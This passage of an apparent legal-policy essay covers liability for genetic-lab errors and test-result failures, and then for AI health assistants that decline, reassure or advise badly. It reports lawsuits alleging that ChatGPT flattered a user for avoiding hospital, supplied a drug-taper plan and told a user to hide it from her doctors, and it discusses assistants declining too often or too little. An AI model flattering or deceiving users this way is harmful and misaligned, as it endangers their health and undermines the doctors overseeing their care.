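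His mother, Amy Williams, sued Athena and its parent company, Quest Diagnostics, in 2016. She alleged that Athena should have called the variant disease-causing and that the neurologist would then have changed the treatment. One of her experts pointed to a paper, published three months before the report and co-written by Athena staff, that linked the variant to Dravet syndrome. Athena's committee reclassified the variant in 2009, apparently based on that paper.

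In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (South Carolina Supreme Court, 2018), the court answered only one question, which came from the federal judge handling the case. The judge had asked whether a genetic laboratory counts as a "licensed health care provider" when it tests for an existing disease at a treating doctor's request. Four of the five justices said yes. The fifth objected that a laboratory does not treat patients face to face and that patients do not choose it.

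The answer mattered because South Carolina bars malpractice claims against such providers after six years, even if the patient could not have discovered the error sooner. Athena's report was more than eight years old when Ms Williams sued. She could still argue that the error was administrative, which would make it ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. The state court did not decide whether Athena had been careless.

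In November 2020 the federal judge ruled for the laboratories without a trial. She found no evidence that the neurologist had received the report, so the claim that a different classification would have changed the treatment was speculation. She also held that no reasonable jury could find the classification wrong. In 2007 Athena knew of only one other patient with the variant, and nobody had confirmed who that patient's father was. Paternity matters because a variant is much more likely to be the cause of a child's disease if neither biological parent carries it.

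The judge added that deciding whether published evidence is strong enough is a professional judgement, not clerical work. Her ruling depended on what scientists knew about one variant in 2007, so a laboratory that classified a variant as uncertain when it was well established as harmful would have a weaker defence.

### Must a laboratory say when a variant changes class?

Athena issued a revised report only in January 2015, after a genetic counsellor asked it to look at the variant again. Ms Williams had sought the original report because she wanted genetic testing before considering another pregnancy. Reclassification can therefore matter to a family even after the patient has died.

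No court has yet held anyone liable for failing to reanalyse a genetic result or to contact a patient about an updated one, according to Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*. *From Genetics to Genomics* explains that providers have a duty to try to reach former patients if the original advice was wrong when they gave it. If the advice was right at the time, US courts have recognised a duty to recontact in only two limited circumstances, one of which is when a treatment requires a later check.

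Most professional bodies distinguish between looking for new evidence and reporting a change that the laboratory has already made. Under European guidelines, laboratories are not expected to reanalyse old data routinely, but a laboratory that reclassifies a variant should issue a new report and contact the referring doctors of patients who may be affected (*Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*). A committee of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says that the laboratory should tell the ordering doctor about significant changes, and that the doctor should then make reasonable efforts to reach the patient. Canadian guidance encourages laboratories to report significant changes but does not recognise recontact as a duty.

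Some scholars, such as Appelbaum and colleagues, cited by Sentell and Zawati, go further and argue that offering a genetic test creates a continuing ethical duty to update the result. Watts and Newson reply that reviewing every uncertain variant is impractical and that nobody promised patients this service when they took the test. In figures the review cites for hereditary cancer testing, 7% of patients had a variant reclassified, and about 12% of reclassifications could significantly alter care. That is roughly 8 patients in every 1,000 tested, though the news may be very important to them.

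Clinicians and laboratory directors also disagree about who should start the review. In one survey, 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should, but only 39% of laboratory directors agreed. The case for a duty is strongest once a laboratory has reclassified a variant, because the scientific work is done and the laboratory may be the only one that knows about the change. A duty to keep searching for new evidence would cost far more.

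### When a result does not reach the right person

Athena faxed and mailed its 2007 report to the geneticist who had ordered the test. He did not remember reading it. His partner saw the boy eleven days after the report's date and later testified that she had never seen the report. The neurologist, who was prescribing the drug, had no copy in his file. The doctors were not defendants, so the court did not decide whether any of them was at fault. It also did not hold the laboratory responsible for what happened to the report after delivery.

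Failures of this kind are common. *'I guess I'll wait to hear'*, a study of British general practice, cites a review of US research that found 6.8% to 62% of laboratory tests had no follow-up. It also cites an analysis of 647 British practices that found 628 of 1,604 hazards in handling laboratory tests (39%) concerned communication. Sending the result to more people does not reliably fix the problem. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes an experiment in which notifying two clinicians of an abnormal result lowered the follow-up rate, because each thought the other would act.

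Irish courts also held the HSE responsible as organiser of the screening programme. The High Court ordered it to pay Mrs Morrissey €10,000 in nominal damages for not telling her about the review of her smears. Courts award nominal damages when they find a breach but no proven loss from it. The Supreme Court of Ireland held the HSE liable for the laboratories' negligence over the misread slides. The HSE was not liable in the way an employer is for its staff, but it had taken responsibility for the programme and owed patients a duty that it could not transfer to contractors.

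Patients can share the blame. In *Pidgeon v Doncaster Health Authority* (Sheffield County Court, 2002), a laboratory misreported a woman's smear, and she refused several further smears before doctors found her cancer. The judge held that her refusals did not break the chain of causation, but considered her two-thirds responsible and reduced her damages accordingly. *Three Medicolegal Cases of Searching for the Stone* advises emergency doctors to explain why follow-up matters and what could happen without it, and to record this explanation. A doctor who has done this can more easily argue that a patient who stayed away was partly at fault. A note reading only "results inconclusive" would be a much weaker defence.

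### Compensation for a lost chance

Even a patient who proves carelessness may lose if she cannot show that it caused her harm. In *Crumlish v Health Service Executive* (High Court of Ireland, 2023), for example, the dispute depended on how large a woman's tumour had been at an earlier time. After an inadequate sample, a patient may have to show that she would have come back for another test, that the test would have found the disease, and that earlier treatment would have worked.

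The traditional rule is all or nothing. If prompt treatment would have given a patient a 60% chance of survival, a court can find that he would probably have survived and award full damages. If the chance would have been 40%, he would probably have died anyway, and the court awards nothing for the lost chance. A careless doctor could therefore escape liability for the deaths of all patients whose chance of survival was below one half even with prompt treatment.

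Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, courts treat the reduced chance of a better outcome as the injury. In Matsuyama v Birnbaum (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award against a doctor who had failed to investigate symptoms of stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the error and valued full damages for his death at $875,000. It awarded 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125.

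The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this approach in Gregg v Scott (2005) by three votes to two. A doctor had told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the delay in diagnosing his cancer cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The majority worried that the doctrine would disrupt the law, since lawyers could recast almost any claim about a delayed diagnosis as a lost chance. It could also reduce awards for patients who now receive full damages, because someone who had a 60% chance of a cure might get only a proportion of that amount.

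South Carolina does not accept the doctrine either, but accepting it would probably not have saved Ms Williams's claim. Under the doctrine, a patient must still prove that the carelessness reduced the chance, and there was no evidence that a differently worded report would have reached the doctor prescribing the drug.

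## Who is liable when an AI assistant's decline goes wrong?

Courts have ruled on laboratories that called doubtful smears normal and on one that called a gene variant uncertain. They do not appear to have ruled yet on an AI health assistant that harmed someone by declining to answer. The main lawsuits over chatbots and medical advice concern advice the chatbot allegedly gave, so any view of liability for declining has to rest on older cases about hospitals, rescuers and products.

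Nobody can sue the assistant itself. The possible defendants are the company that developed it, a hospital or insurer that offers it to patients, and a clinician who supervises it.

| What went wrong | Example | Who might be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The decline did not mention urgent care | A user with crushing chest pain reads only "I can't give medical advice" | A hospital or insurer, if the assistant is part of its service; with a general assistant, perhaps no one |
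| The decline reassured the user | "I can't assess this mole, but yours is probably nothing to worry about" | The developer, or the hospital or insurer |
| The assistant answered when it should have declined | It tells a user with a blood clot to rest at home | The developer, and any hospital or insurer that offered the assistant |
| A promised handover never happened | "A nurse will call you today", but no nurse has the message | Whoever made the promise |

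A supervising clinician's liability depends mostly on whether the case reached them. A physician who approves each message before the patient sees it, as in the g-AMIE trial, has a doctor's usual duties. A doctor who never received the case is hard to blame, though the hospital that designed the handover may be at fault. A clinician who nominally oversees thousands of chats but has no time to read them is in the worst position. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

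### When is there a duty to help?

In England and most US states, someone who did not create a danger has no general duty to rescue another person from it, so a doctor on a train may legally ignore a fellow passenger's chest pain. The California Supreme Court confirmed in Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021) that a duty to protect normally arises only if the defendant created the risk or there was a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and its patient.

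The family of the user with chest pain would therefore probably lose against the developer of a general assistant, because the decline left the user no worse off than before. The family could reply that a company that promotes its assistant for health questions owes its users more than a passing stranger would. A court might accept that argument, but doing so would extend the law. A hospital that puts an assistant on its patient website has a much weaker defence, because it already owes its patients a duty of care.

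A duty can also arise from starting to help. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, covers people who take on a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety. They must perform it with reasonable care, even if they do it for free. If they are careless, they are liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk or if the other person came to harm by relying on them.

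The promised handover fits this rule well. Suppose an assistant tells a woman with a swollen leg that it has sent her case to a nurse, who will call within the hour. No message goes out, and she waits at home overnight with a clot that a hospital would have treated. If she would otherwise have gone to the hospital, she was harmed because she relied on the promise. A plain decline would have been medically safer for her and would have reduced the company's legal risk. An assistant should not say it has handed over a case until the clinic's system has confirmed receipt.

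Under a comment on section 323, a helper may normally stop at any time unless the help has left the person worse off. An assistant that declines straight away probably hasn't done that. One that questions a man about his weak arm for forty minutes before declining may have, because a weak arm can be a sign of stroke, and stroke treatment depends on speed.

In Hamil v. Bashline (1978), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied section 323 to a case in which a test gave no result. A man arrived at a hospital with severe chest pain, and the ECG machine did not work. Staff could not find another, so his wife took him to a doctor's office, where he died. Her expert put his chance of survival with proper treatment at 75%. The court held that once there was evidence that the hospital's carelessness had increased the risk, a jury could decide whether it had caused the death. The claim was that the hospital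 had accepted an emergency patient and then done nothing else for him, not merely that it had failed to get a reading.

### Misleading information at the front desk

The UK Supreme Court's decision in Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018) is the closest precedent for a decline that reassures. Michael Darnley went to an emergency department in 2010 after someone hit him on the head. The receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, but a nurse would have assessed him within 30 minutes because he had a head injury. He left after 19 minutes without telling anyone. He was bleeding inside his skull, and by the time surgeons operated he had permanent brain damage.

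The lower courts ruled against him, partly because the receptionist was not a clinician and had given no medical advice. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed their decision, holding that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information that could foreseeably lead to physical injury, whoever gave it. The trial judge had found that Mr Darnley would have stayed if he had heard the correct waiting time, so his decision to leave did not break the chain of causation.

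A hospital's assistant does the receptionist's job when it declines to assess a symptom and adds that the next appointment is in three weeks. If the hospital also has a same-day clinic for that symptom, the assistant has given the user misleading information without making a diagnosis. The ruling may not extend to general assistants, because the hospital had already booked Mr Darnley in as a patient, which they don't do. English decisions also don't bind American courts.

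One judge in the Court of Appeal had worried that liability would lead hospitals to tell receptionists to say nothing about waiting times. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, because hospitals did not have to predict each patient's wait to the minute and receptionists could give the right information as easily as the wrong information. Similarly, an assistant can avoid saying that a mole is probably harmless without being able to diagnose it.

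A hospital could not avoid liability by blaming the software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger, even though another page of its website had the correct rule. The sum was only about C$650 plus interest and fees, and the decision binds no other court, but the reasoning would apply to a hospital too. An insurer in the United States might have another defence, because federal law on employer health plans blocks many state lawsuits over coverage decisions, though advice about symptoms is not obviously a coverage decision.

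### Is an AI assistant a product?

Under product liability law, an injured person can often win by showing that a product was defective, without proving carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about.

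American courts have long hesitated to apply these rules to information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product.

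A more recent case concerned Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. A mother sued over her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence. This was an early ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

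If other courts adopt that distinction, they may treat the four failures differently. A missing check for emergency symptoms, or a handover button that sends nothing, is a design fault. A reassuring sentence looks more like the text of the mushroom book. Plaintiffs will argue that the company trained the model to write such sentences, so they are evidence of a design fault too.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. Private parties cannot normally enforce a directive against each other, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while. The old rules also continue to cover models already on sale, unless the company modifies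 them substantially. Developers replace their models often, so this exemption for older models will not matter for long.

Several of the directive's provisions would help someone harmed by a decline. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, such as its records of similar conversations, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the old law that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader had suffered a toxic reaction after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have said minutes. AI companies will probably cite that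 case, and their opponents will reply that an assistant, unlike a newspaper, is software.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

At least four lawsuits filed since May 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving harmful medical advice through ChatGPT. The table shows what the plaintiffs allege.

| Plaintiff | Filed | Alleged advice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of Sam Nelson | May 2026 | How to combine drugs | Fatal overdose at 19 |
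| Scott Winters | July 2026 | To rest at home and not go to the hospital | Near-fatal blood clots in both lungs |
| David Rosenthal | October 2026 | Which medicines to take, and in what doses | Hospital stay for mental health problems |
| Parents of Bowen Wan | October 2026 | How to stop taking an epilepsy drug | Death at 31 |

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives the most detailed account, but only from the side of Mr Winters, a former pastor from Florida whose lawyers wrote it. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb. It listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. By 2025 the model, GPT-4o, was allegedly suggesting diagnoses, doses of supplements and combinations of prescription drugs.

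In June 2025 Mr Winters had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. ChatGPT allegedly attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It also allegedly suggested the condition would not become serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as probably minor, he had massive clots in both lungs and called an ambulance.

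The complaint contains two accounts of how the advice harmed him. His doctors concluded that the clots formed because he moved so little, so the advice to rest may have caused the illness. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness, in which case he was already ill and the advice delayed his treatment. The second account is closer to the laboratory cases and probably harder to prove. OpenAI could point out that an ambulance crew examined him after the church episode and found him stable, and that relatives urged him to see a doctor.

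According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, OpenAI told Futurism that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. OpenAI also said that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue.

Mr Rosenthal, who lives in Washington State, says ChatGPT also reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). His suit alleges that this advice broke California law.

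Ms Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, had lost her job and worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, was making it hard for her to find words in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in 25 days, told her to hide it from her doctors and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures (Guetta, 2026, *אל תספרי לרופא*, Hebrew for "don't tell the doctor"). The Straits Times reported that doctors called the reduction unsafe and that she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (*She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the version she used is no longer available and that it has since improved how ChatGPT responds to urgent situations. It had said much the same about Mr Nelson's death.

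These four cases are at an early stage. No court has tested whether stopping the drug contributed to Ms Wan's death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). In February 2026, several older lawsuits over suicides and other harms involving ChatGPT joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law), and rulings there could influence the medical cases.

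None of the four plaintiffs blames OpenAI for declining to answer. The Nelson case comes closest, because his parents say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and that a later model gave him the advice. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports their allegation that the company deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged. The earlier refusal helps their case because it suggests that OpenAI already had a safer design.

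### Licensing and chatbot laws

Practising medicine without a licence is illegal in every US state, and the suits try to use this against OpenAI. Mr Winters's lawyers cite section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the ban, and section 4999.9, which prohibits AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed person. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff, unless it shows that it took due care.

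Section 4999.9 seems a poor fit for Mr Winters's case because it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after his clots, and the complaint quotes nothing in which ChatGPT claimed to be a human doctor. The older ban on unlicensed practice was already in force, but a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software suggests a diagnosis. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, Ms Wan's parents similarly argue that designing a schedule for reducing a drug amounted to practising medicine.

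Licensing laws punish people for giving advice but not for withholding it, so on their own they favour declining. But Mr Winters's lawyers also want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. Under that standard, a doctor who drops a patient mid-treatment without reasonable notice can be liable for abandonment. If courts applied that standard to chatbots in full, it would be legally risky for an assistant that had discussed someone's symptoms for months to reply one day that it does not give medical advice.

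Several states have passed laws about chatbots. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating declines. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. Refusing to discuss suicide without giving a referral could therefore be a breach, and a user injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. However, the law covers chatbots that meet people's social needs, and it has no equivalent duty for chest pain.

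Consumer protection law applies to what a company promises. If a company advertises that its assistant connects users to a nurse and it often doesn't, the advertisement is misleading even if no one has been harmed. Mr Winters's lawyers use California's Unfair Competition Law to argue that OpenAI promoted safeguards that routinely failed. Under that law, private plaintiffs can recover money they paid and obtain court orders, which could stop false promises of a handover, but they can't get compensation for an injury.

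### Do disclaimers protect the company?

ChatGPT's standard label said that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Mr Winters's lawyers call the label small and inadequate. A company can use such a label in three ways, each with limits.

The label may count as the warning that product liability law requires. But an adequate warning has to describe the danger clearly enough for someone to avoid it, and "Can make mistakes" does not distinguish a wrong date from a missed blood clot. American courts also generally hold that a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have built a safer one.

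The company may also argue that the user had no good reason to rely on the assistant, or was partly at fault for doing so. This argument is stronger if the user saw a specific warning at the right moment, and weaker if the company has promoted the product for health questions. The Winters complaint cites OpenAI's statement that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health advice, and its launch of a health product for them. Both would count against a defense based on a general statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor.

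A company may also put a waiver in its terms of service, but courts often refuse to enforce waivers for physical injury. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence. The court reasoned that people who need an essential service can't bargain over its terms. UK law prevents businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, and the new EU directive does not allow companies to exclude their liability under it by contract.

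California lets practitioners of alternative medicine work without a medical licence if they tell clients in writing that they are not licensed doctors and get a signed acknowledgement. They lose this protection if they do certain dangerous things, such as recommending that someone stop taking a prescribed drug. Advice like that Ms Wan allegedly received would fall outside the exemption, whatever an AI company disclosed.

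When an assistant declines to judge a mole, a warning that the mole may still be harmful should help the company's defence more than "I am not a medical professional", because it addresses the user's likely mistake of assuming that the mole is harmless.

### Would liability make assistants decline too often?

A company chooses its thresholds partly to avoid lawsuits, and the cost rule shows how the law could distort that choice. The table uses the earlier invented costs of 100 for a missed case, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a decline. It assumes that half of users follow up after a decline and all follow up after a warning, that a company pays for every missed case the law attributes to it, and that nobody sues over a false alarm. The first figure in each pair is for a user with a 1% chance of serious disease, and the second is for a user with a 20% chance.

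| Reply | Total harm | Company pays if only answers create liability | Company pays if declines do too |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's nothing serious" | 1 / 20 | 1 / 20 | 1 / 20 |
| Decline | 1.5 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 10 |
| "This looks serious" | 4.95 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If only answers create liability, the company can avoid all of it by never telling anyone that they are fine. That policy is wrong for the user at low risk, for whom reassurance would do the least harm. If declines also create liability, the company can avoid it only by warning everyone. A warning would be the best reply for the user at 20% risk but the worst for the user at 1%. Liability for declines would therefore help people with alarming symptoms, but it might produce many false alarms for everyone else.

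Actual negligence law is less crude than this, because a company that took reasonable care before reassuring someone would not be liable. That could create the opposite problem, because a company might conclude that a confident answer is easier to defend than a decline. It can argue that the evidence at the time supported a wrong answer, whereas its own records of a decline show that the system was unsure and offered nothing further. Nahar and colleagues also found in an experiment that users are less satisfied with declines than with wrong answers, which gives companies a commercial reason to answer.

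The orders that Mr Winters's lawyers request could go too far in remedying bad answers. One would make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusals. That could have blocked the reply about Mr Winters's numb thigh, which the complaint itself treats as acceptable because it included advice on when to seek care. The other would make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. That could cut off a user who needs to be told to call an ambulance, unless the final message included that advice.

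Designers of suicide safeguards face the same choice. A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had intentionally trained ChatGPT not to cut off conversations about suicide (eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). There are good reasons not to abandon someone in crisis. But the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, later sued OpenAI, alleging that continuing the conversation did terrible harm. Neither stopping nor continuing is safe unless the assistant also directs the person to someone who can help.

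The complaint argues that OpenAI could clearly have built such a stop, because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. This shows that refusing is technically possible, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse in the right cases, since a famous lyric is much easier to recognise than a lung clot in someone who reports dizziness. Refusing a lyric by mistake also harms nobody's health.

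### A safe harbour for good declines

A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from liability if they meet set conditions. Good Samaritan laws protect people who help in an emergency, though usually not if they are grossly careless. The RISE Act, a bill US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how the products work and where they fail. The bill would do little to protect developers when an assistant declines to answer a member of the public, because no professional is involved.

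A legislature could write a narrower rule for health assistants. A company would have a defence to a claim over a decline if its assistant had first checked for signs of an emergency, told the user what to do and by when, and not suggested that the lack of an answer was good news. The defence would not apply if the company had promised a handover that did not take place. Such a rule would resemble those for reporting unusable laboratory specimens.

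One objection is that companies would attach the same approved paragraph to every health question. Declining would then carry no legal risk while answering still would, which is the first situation in the table. One remedy is to protect careful answers in the same way. Another is to allow the defence only if the company publishes how often its assistant declines, why, and how many of those cases are later resolved. A fixed limit on the decline rate would be a mistake because it would encourage guessing.

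It would also be hard to decide whether a company had met the conditions. A rule that required only that a safeguard be installed would protect OpenAI even when ChatGPT Health's unreliable crisis message failed to appear. The rule should therefore depend on what the particular user saw and on whether the company had tested the safeguard on realistic conversations.

Finally, if an assistant met every condition and still missed an unusual emergency, the safe harbour would leave the injured patient without compensation. Legislators could soften this by having the conditions create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a patient could rebut with evidence that the company knew of the fault. They could also set up a fund that pays people without proof of fault, like the one the United States created for vaccine injuries in the 1980s, which is financed by a small tax on each dose. Vaccine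 injuries are easier to identify, however, because the programme lists recognised injuries and the time within which each should appear. A fund for declines would have to work out what each claimant would have done if the assistant had replied differently.
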